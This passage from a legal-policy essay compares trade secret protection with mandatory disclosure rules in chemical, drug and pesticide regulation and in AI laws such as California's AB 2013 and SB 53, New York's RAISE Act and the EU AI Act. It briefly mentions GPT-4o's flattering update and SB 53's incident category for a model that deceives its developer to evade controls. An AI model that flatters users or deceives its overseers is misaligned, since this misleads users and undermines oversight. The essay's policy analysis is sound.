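Bonetti and colleagues also cite research by Fetter and others suggesting that operators used the disclosure forms to copy the fluids of more productive wells. That copying may have been good for energy production, but it harmed the firms being copied in the way trade secret exemptions are meant to prevent. This supports keeping the detailed recipe out of a form whose purpose is to reduce pollution.

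### Disclosure that nobody reads

Other evidence is less encouraging. Since the 1980s, American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Bonetti and colleagues describe the research on its effects as mixed, partly because there is little emissions data from before reporting began.

Later research undermined the evidence for restaurant hygiene grades, once a favorite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades from 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised earlier admissions across Southern California, and the decline as it ended was mistaken for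 an effect of the grades.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known sceptics of mandatory disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it is among the most common forms of regulation and among the least successful. People receive too many disclosures, don't read most of them, and often can't understand or use the ones they do read. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. A company may even benefit, since it can say it warned the customer.

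Their criticism applies mainly to documents meant to help ordinary people make complicated decisions, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. Few people near a fracked well needed to read a chemical form, because a reporter or local campaigner could read it and tell the others. The operator had reason to care because protests could threaten its business. A disclosure law can therefore work with very few readers if they understand the subject and can put pressure on the company.

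The format of the data matters too. For years, FracFocus published its data in a form that computers could not easily analyze. SkyTruth, an environmental group, repeatedly criticized this until the registry released a machine-readable database in 2015. Bonetti and colleagues found that water quality improved further after the registry became easier to use.

Meehan (2023) makes a similar argument about AI in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*. She wants a properly funded agency, audits by independent researchers, and financial penalties for companies and their leaders. She also warns that large companies may support disclosure rules because smaller competitors will struggle to comply. A long safety report would repeat the failures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe if no qualified person examined it and it had no consequences for the developer.

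### Sorting five AI items

The rules for chemicals, medicines and pesticides suggest how to treat some of what AI developers keep secret.

| Item | Category | Closest equivalent | Treatment it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Know-how | A manufacturing process | Keep secret |
| Training method | Know-how | The proportions in a mixture | Keep secret, except for a step that causes harm |
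| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Safety data | A clinical report | Publish, including bad results, but remove anything that would help an attacker |
| Incident records | Safety data | Side effects in a trial | Publish what happened, when, and which model was involved |
| Test methods | Both | The methods section of a pesticide study | Publish enough for readers to judge the result |

The exception for training methods exists because a production process can itself be the hazard. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) describes the case of sulfathiazole, an antibacterial drug that the Winthrop Chemical Company sold in 1941. Winthrop had put the tablet-making machines for two different drugs next to each other, and the drugs got mixed up, which killed people. The company tried to hide the problem. The FDA issued a press release describing the contamination and the relevant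 details of the factory, including the position of the machines. It later used what it had learned to write manufacturing standards for the whole industry.

A training method can cause trouble in a similar way. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Other developers could learn from that mistake without OpenAI publishing the rest of its method.

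Test methods are the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose a developer reports that its model could not help beginners make a dangerous virus. The result means little unless readers know how many people took part, how long they had, whether the model's usual refusals were switched off, and what counted as success. All of that is safety data, as were the methods sections without which the glyphosate studies were hard to judge.

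But the same test may include an efficient technique that a rival could copy, as in Hattingh's example, and instructions that would help an attacker. Publishing the exact questions could also make the test unreliable for later models. American pesticide law and the EMA's redactions in the PTC case both protected some details of a company's measurement methods.

A regulator could let a developer keep a detail secret if leaving it out could not change a competent reader's conclusion about the risk. The developer should publish any other detail unless doing so would help an attacker or give away a valuable technique. Somebody outside the company still needs to see details withheld for either reason, because otherwise the developer would be the only judge of its own test.

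## Can a government make a company publish a trade secret?

American pesticide law has let officials publish a company's safety studies since Congress changed it in 1978. Monsanto, which made weedkillers, challenged the change in court. The Supreme Court ruled in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a government can publish trade secrets but may have to pay the company, chiefly when it had promised to keep them secret.

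The duty to pay comes from the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation".

### Monsanto's safety studies

A company had to register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it, and the application included the formula and studies of the product's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such studies. It objected both to their publication and to the EPA's ability to consult them when a competitor applied to register a similar product, which saved the competitor the cost of repeating them.

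The Court accepted that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property, and that the owner loses it once the secret is public. Whether publication was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts how the answer changed with the statute:

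| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute said at the time | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about publication | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA may not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA may publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

The protection for Monsanto's studies depended on when it submitted them. Before 1972, nobody had promised it confidentiality, and the Court thought a company in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation should have foreseen that the government might one day favor disclosure. Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could rely on an explicit assurance of confidentiality. After 1978, it knew the terms before it applied, and it could sell its pesticides abroad instead if it valued the secrecy of its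 studies more than the American market.

Monsanto could not stop publication even for the middle period. A lower court had blocked publication, but the Supreme Court set that order aside and told the company to claim compensation afterward.

The Court also limited which losses can count as a taking. A loss may qualify if publication helps a competitor improve its own product, but not if customers stop buying a pesticide because publication revealed its harmful side effects. In the second case, the company has lost sales rather than an advantage over its rivals. This distinction appears only in a footnote, but it is nearly the same as the one between know-how and safety data.

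### Three factors and a cigarette recipe

The Court took its approach from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), in which a railroad company wanted to build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal and the city refused permission. In such disputes courts consider three factors:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the government has interfered with reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment;
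- the character of the government's action, such as whether it seizes property physically or adjusts economic burdens for the common good.

No formula says how much each factor weighs. In Monsanto, the owner's expectations were enough to settle the case.

The same factors helped cigarette makers defeat Massachusetts in court in 2002. A 1996 state law required them to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In Philip Morris v. Reilly, the federal appeals court in Boston ruled for the companies, although the judges in the majority did not agree on all the reasons. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella stressed that the companies had invested heavily in their recipes and guarded them closely, that publication would destroy the secrets, and that the benefit to health was uncertain. He thought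 the bargain in Monsanto did not help the state, because Massachusetts offered the companies only permission to keep selling a legal product.

The doubt about the health benefit was reasonable, since people can't learn much about what is in the smoke from a list of additives. The law covered harmless flavorings as well as dangerous additives. A narrower law, limited to substances that become toxic when burned, would have revealed less of each recipe and given smokers more useful information.

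In 2025 the Ninth Circuit took a different view of what a company gets in return. An Oregon law requires drug manufacturers that raise the price of certain medicines by 10% or more in a year to report their costs, profits and reasons for the increase. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drug industry's trade association argued that every use of that exception would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that access to a highly regulated market is a benefit much like a pesticide registration, and that a manufacturer can avoid the law by not selling in Oregon.

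The industry called that choice illusory, and Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) gave its argument some support. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the government could not demand 47% of a farm's raisins in exchange for letting the farmers sell the rest. But the justices distinguished raisins from hazardous products, whose sellers may have to disclose health and safety information. As early as 1919, in a case about table syrup, the Court had held that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds secret was subject to the state's right to require a fair description of the product.

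The Oregon ruling is narrow, and a manufacturer could still sue over a particular publication. Because the association challenged the exception as a whole, before the state had ever used it, it had to show that no use could be lawful. The judges could imagine lawful uses, such as publishing only part of a secret compilation of data.

The association, PhRMA (2026), told the Supreme Court in its petition that the decision left drug companies unable to claim a taking at all. One question it asked the Court to decide is whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically" lack reasonable expectations of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

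### The right to say nothing

A company that wins a takings case usually gets money, but one that wins under the First Amendment can block the law. Companies therefore now commonly argue that mandatory disclosure violates their freedom of speech, which includes a right to stay silent. How much protection a company gets depends on which of three tests the court applies.

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and has tailored the law narrowly to it. Few laws survive.

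Intermediate scrutiny applies to most commercial speech. It comes from Central Hudson (1980), in which New York had banned an electric utility from running ads that promoted electricity use. Under this test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary, although courts accept a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose.

The most lenient test comes from Zauderer (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under this test, a government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

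Most of the argument is therefore about whether the disclosure counts as commercial speech. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit held that it did, even though manufacturers had to explain why they had raised a price, and the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Oregon had no data showing that disclosure lowers prices, but the majority thought it "common sense" that publishing information about prices and costs would help buyers negotiate. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting, would have let Oregon demand a drug's sales revenue and price history, but he thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy forced it to give an opinion on a politically charged subject.

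The same court drew a similar line when it ruled on California's climate laws on November 9, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, which are facts about the companies themselves. It applied strict scrutiny to requirements to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, and found both probably unconstitutional. The risk reports would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

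The vote was 2–1, and the ruling is preliminary. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the dissenting judge would also have blocked the requirement that companies report their own emissions, arguing that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 applies these arguments to AI. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, has had to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics. They include:

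- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or altered the data;
- when it collected the data and first used it;
- whether it used synthetic data, which is data that a computer generated.

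The law exempts a few systems, such as those that only operate aircraft, but has no exemption for trade secrets. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It said competitors could learn from the summaries which data to collect for their own models, and its complaint called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports. The company made two separate claims about its property. One was that California was appropriating its secrets outright. The other was that the law reduced their value so much that it failed the three-factor test. xAI also argued that the law compelled it to speak and was too vague to follow.

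The claim of outright appropriation is the weaker of the two. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret, and he doubts that a general summary would reveal one. If xAI had invented a way to filter data, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data but not how. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published summaries. Popular AI describes OpenAI's and xAI's as lists of broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. Coca-Cola's label similarly lists "natural flavors" without naming the oils.

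On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win, but the judge found only "a distinct possibility" that it would, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On the speech claim, Popular AI reports that he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

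xAI could say that it had to speak in generalities, because describing a secret in a public lawsuit would destroy it. But American courts let companies file secrets under seal, and the judge in the Coca-Cola case was ready to protect an entire formula that way. A company that asks a court to protect a secret should be able to tell the judge in confidence what it is.

xAI's property claim is strongest for models released before the law existed. California can make disclosure a condition of doing business there, but a company that released a model in 2022 can't undo that decision. Hattingh thinks this makes the state's argument considerably weaker for older models. These models are in a similar position to Monsanto's earliest data, because in both cases the law didn't address secrecy and no official had promised it. Monsanto lost its claim over that data partly because its industry had long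 been regulated, and the AI industry has not. Hattingh replies that AI developers had no tradition of protection to rely on either, and that California already required disclosure about products from cookware to pesticides.

xAI appealed, and California told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Three judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end, a fair question about a law that does not say how detailed a summary has to be. By November 28 the court had not published a decision, according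 to Popular AI. Companies must comply in the meantime. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so even a loss would leave its constitutional claims undecided.

### Is a data summary like an ingredient label?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and wants the court to apply the mild Zauderer test. The comparison is useful for an artist who wants to know whether a company trains on copyrighted pictures, or a user worried about personal data, but less useful for safety. A person with a peanut allergy can use a food label to avoid peanuts, but few people could predict a model's behavior from a list of broad data sources.

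*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), by two of the nonprofit's lawyers, gives a more alarming example. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset that developers had used to train an early image generator. They found the images because they could inspect the dataset itself. A summary that said "images from the public internet" would not have revealed the problem, although it might have told them where to look.

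*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that backs the law, argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. It adds that without transparency, nobody outside the company can tell whether a developer has done this. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, but a truthful answer could be too general to show whether they removed this material, and test results would be better evidence.

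### A duty to publish dangerous-capability tests

Suppose a state required each frontier AI developer to publish, before releasing a model, the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a beginner make a virus or break into a power company's computers. The law would have no trade secret exemption but would let developers leave out anything that could help an attacker. Under the three factors, the law would probably survive a takings claim.

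The economic impact, as courts count it, would be small. Suppose a developer loses $100 million in sales because hospitals read the published results and choose another model, and the report also reveals a testing technique worth $5 million to rivals. Under the reasoning in Monsanto's footnote, only the $5 million could count toward a taking. The developer could avoid most of that loss if the law let it report the results and the main conditions of the test without the technique.

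The developer's expectations would depend on timing. A company that ran its tests after the law took effect would be in the same position as Monsanto after 1978. But if a developer had given older results to a federal agency under a written promise of secrecy, and Congress then ordered the agency to publish them, the developer could point to Monsanto's middle period and ask for compensation. Officials who want to be able to publish the results later should therefore be careful what they promise when they ask to see a model.

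The character of the government's action would favor the state, which would be trying to prevent deaths, not to seize anything for its own use. The developer would reply that nobody needs a license to sell an AI model, so the state gives it nothing in return. Torruella's opinion supports that reply but the Ninth Circuit's does not, so the answer might depend on where the developer sued, unless the Supreme Court takes the Oregon case.

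A free-speech challenge would be more dangerous to the law, and much would depend on the wording of the required disclosure. "The model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly" is a fact about the company's own product, like a figure for its own emissions, whereas "The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe" is a forecast, closer to the climate-risk reports that failed. California's SB 53, which makes large developers assess catastrophic risk, may be open to this objection. In the climate case, the court thought the state could pursue its aims in other ways, such as estimating emissions itself. That alternative is weaker for AI, because a state cannot test a model that the developer has not released.

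The state could also make the law easier to defend in court by having developers send their results to an agency that publishes them. In the Oregon case, the court noted that judges have repeatedly approved this arrangement because the company does not have to deliver the government's message itself. AB 2013 instead makes developers post the summary on their own websites.

### How wide should the power be?

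Legal scholars disagree about how freely officials should use this power. Morten thinks American agencies can publish many more corporate secrets than they do. The Trade Secrets Act allows officials to release secrets when another law authorizes it, and he believes agencies interpret their authority too narrowly because they fear lawsuits. He also wants agencies to share some secrets with researchers who agree not to use them commercially, much as readers of European drug-trial reports must.

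Oregon's experience supports his account of timid agencies. By December 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their price reports, according to figures the industry gave the court, and the state had published none of them. When a judge asked whether the lawsuit had influenced this, the state's lawyer said it was "possible". A company can therefore benefit from a challenge even if it eventually loses.

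Keller and Aplin, who oppose removing trade secret protection from whole areas of public interest, could also cite Oregon's law. It does not define when the public interest requires disclosure, so a manufacturer can't tell which of its secrets are at risk, and an official who wants to publish one has no standard to rely on. But Keller and Aplin's objection applies much less to a law that specifies what companies must publish, as the American pesticide statute has done since 1978.

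The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive gives officials no general power to publish secrets in the public interest, and leaves that to other laws, such as those on medicines and pesticides. Like the American immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, its own public-interest provisions only protect people who have disclosed something. The European protection is broader, covering whistleblowers and anyone exercising freedom of expression, including journalists. An employee who took evidence of a dangerous AI model to a newspaper would therefore have a clearer defense in Europe than in the United States.

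Hattingh is more concerned with timing. Courts protect what a company could reasonably expect when it invested, so the first AI disclosure laws will affect what developers can claim later. If legislatures wait, or write broad exemptions for trade secrets, companies will build their businesses around secrecy and have a stronger case against any change. He therefore thinks now is a good time to set the rules, while expectations are still forming.

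One objection is that his argument lets a government abolish a property right by announcing in advance that it won't respect it. The Supreme Court has been uneasy about that. In Palazzolo v. Rhode Island (2001), a case about coastal wetlands, it refused to treat a landowner's claim as automatically lost just because he gained title after the restriction took effect. A state that declared every AI trade secret open to publication would raise the same concern and discourage research. But a law that told developers in advance to expect publication of their safety test results, but not of their training methods, would impose little more than pesticide makers have had to accept since 1978.

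## What must frontier AI developers publish, and what may they black out?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that specify in advance which safety information frontier AI developers must publish. All three let a developer black out its trade secrets, and none gives officials a clear right to read the blacked-out text. The laws build on a study that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill.

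### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know the most about their models, so a state should use their expertise, but someone else should be able to check what they say. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

Its main historical evidence comes from tobacco and oil. Cigarette makers paid for public statements that cast doubt on the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. The first required warning, in 1966, was a single cautious line because the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. A 1968 study for the oil companies' trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

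Bommasani and colleagues chose industries that deceived people, so these cases aren't evidence that AI developers are doing the same. But they show that outsiders may be unable to tell an honest company from a dishonest one until lawsuits bring out internal documents. By then it may be too late to protect the public, and the company may have to pay heavily. The four largest American cigarette makers settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

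According to the report, AI developers disclose too little about how they acquire data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release, and about how people use the models afterward. The report generally favors public disclosure, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens often notice harm before officials do.

On trade secrets, the report suggests that a company can publish what its competitors already know without much harm to itself, and can give more sensitive information to the government if the government can keep it safe. The first suggestion is sound but doesn't solve much, since information that competitors already know is hardly secret. The difficult cases are real secrets that affect safety, and for those the report relies on confidential disclosure. California's legislature adopted only part of that idea.

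### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Governor's Office (2025) linked the act to the report, and the California Legislature endorsed the report's principles in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies. A start-up with less revenue that trained an equally powerful model would have to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

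A large developer must publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework covering ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But the law doesn't set how strict the framework has to be, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

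The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the company releases a new model. It must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer covered by the law can no longer release a model and publish its safety results weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The incident reports and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the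 office must report anonymized, combined information about incidents to the legislature and the governor each year.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A foreign spy could therefore copy a company's best model without triggering a report, even though a warning would be most useful to the state before anyone got hurt.

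The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just qualifies as large. Only the attorney general can sue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. So a company may be able to hide a detail of a bad result, but it can't then announce that the model passed.

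An earlier, stronger version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Its supporters removed the audits and raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### Grounds for redaction

Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the original for five years.

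Because SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, the attorney general can enforce it against a company that blacks out an embarrassing but harmless fact. But the law doesn't require the company to give anyone the unredacted version, and it creates no procedure for challenging a redaction short of a lawsuit. Nor does it require anyone to weigh a trade secret against the public's need to know. American chemical law, by contrast, requires the EPA to disclose a secret when people need protection from an unreasonable risk.

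A company can also avoid the redaction rule by writing less. The transparency report only has to include summaries of risk assessments, so the company can leave out a detail without marking or explaining the gap. Readers may learn more from a redacted passage than from a summary, because the redaction shows that something is missing.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language like California's. The redaction rule is almost identical to California's.

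The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework and to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, with large developers paying for it. The office may also consider requiring more reporting or publication, including having companies send it their frameworks. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

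Illinois went further in July 2026 by becoming the first American state to require independent audits, according to Dougherty (2026). Dougherty also reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the US AI market. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

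The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes, and may require the work to be done on its premises. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, after making its own redactions, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy.

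### Europe gives more to the regulator

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, while most information about severe risks goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

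A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories promise to give the AI Office their complete safety framework and a detailed report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if doing so would help to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

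A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for one violation. But a European citizen may learn no more about a model's dangers than a Californian does, and has to trust the AI Office to read the companies' reports carefully.

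### No federal duty to publish

No federal statute makes American developers publish a safety framework or the results of their risk tests. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that goal. The order can't override a state law by itself, but Congress could. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

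In late September 2026, leaders of AI companies met Trump and endorsed a plan that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, would rather have Congress copy his law (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

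Two bills proposed in Congress in 2025, neither of which has become law, take different approaches to trade secrets. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing program before release, and to give officials code, training data and weights on request. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. Hattingh points out that a company that wanted this protection could redact a trade secret only if the secret was "unrelated to the safety" of the product.

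*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says governments and companies are beginning to broadly agree on how to regulate frontier AI. But it warns that seemingly minor disputes over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

### One redaction under four laws

Suppose a developer invents a cheap test that shows within a week how much its model would help a beginner make a virus. The model scores just below the developer's danger threshold. As in Hattingh's example, a rival could copy the test from its basic idea, so the developer blacks out the two pages of its safety framework that describe the method and labels them "Trade secret: proprietary evaluation technique." The public learns that the model passed, but can't tell whether the test would have caught a dangerous model.

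| Law | Who can read the two pages? | Who can contest the redaction? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody outside the company, unless the attorney general investigates | The attorney general, by suing |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, unless the new office requires companies to send it the originals | The attorney general, by suing |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The company's auditor | The auditor can report a violation, and the attorney general can sue |
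| European Union, under the code | The AI Office | The AI Office can question the test, but the company need not publish the method |

In California, the attorney general would probably lose. The method is a real trade secret, publishing it would destroy its value, and the law makes no exception for information the public needs. A lawsuit could help only by exposing a false claim of secrecy.

New York's office could do more if it used its rulemaking power to demand unredacted frameworks. The statute lets the office require copies but doesn't specify whether they must be complete, so the office should make that clear in the rule.

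The Illinois auditor would read the pages and could report that the redaction was unnecessary. But the auditor's job is to check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and a company can follow both while using a poor test. The officials who could act on the auditor's doubts would receive a report that the company had redacted. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some, but it does not entitle them to any.

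European officials can best judge the test because they can read the method and question the company about it. An independent scientist who might spot a flaw cannot read the method in any jurisdiction unless the company or one of these officials asks for help.

### Two proposed fixes

Hattingh criticized the American redaction rules in September 2025, when they were still in bills. The New York and Illinois drafts let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety framework, but the final laws dropped that power. Illinois kept its audit, which covers the redaction rule. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims, and little in the final law resolves that doubt.

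His first proposal, a public-interest limit, would bar a company from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact the information for another valid reason, such as public safety, and the law could exempt items like model weights by name. In the example, the company might satisfy this rule by publishing the number of trials, the definition of success and how often the test misses a dangerous model. If readers still couldn't judge the result, the company would have to reveal the method.

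Hattingh cites precedents in a California environmental law that denies trade secret protection to certain "health and safety data" and in Pennsylvania storage tank rules that can require disclosure of secrets that affect public health.

The second proposal is a procedure for challenging redactions. The company would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the law. If the attorney general objected, the company could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest trade secret claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

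Developers have mostly responded by opposing disclosure in other disputes, most clearly in xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A public-interest limit on trade secrets would probably worry companies more than that summary does, because it could expose information that everyone agrees is a trade secret.

A developer could also object that nobody knows what "reasonably informed" means. Companies might then find it safest to write a vaguer framework that contains nothing worth redacting. This problem is serious because Hattingh's proposal lets companies choose much of what they include. A legislature could reduce it by listing the facts about a test that a company must always publish.

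Other objections are easier to answer. An attorney general's office full of AI secrets would attract hackers, but officials could read the unredacted documents at the company, as Illinois auditors may have to. Reviews could also fall behind, as they have at the EPA, but the EPA has thousands of claims to review, and only a handful of companies are large frontier developers.

Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, because it would stop companies from coming to expect permanent secrecy. But there is a good case for starting with the procedure. It would burden an honest company little, and officials would learn from it how often real trade secrets keep the public from understanding a risk. New York's rulemaking clause already weakens any such expectation by giving companies notice that they may have to publish more.

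### The first year of SB 53

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law. It kept its older, voluntary safety policy as a separate document. A company that does this can put its cautious promises in the document the state enforces and its ambitious ones in the voluntary one.

The published frameworks let critics check developers' conduct against their own commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

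Redactions are harder to track because SB 53 doesn't require the state to keep a register of them. Anyone who wants to know how often companies claim trade secrets has to go through their documents one by one. When a company writes only "Appendix redacted", as Anthropic did in its February risk report, readers also can't tell whether it was protecting the public or its profits.

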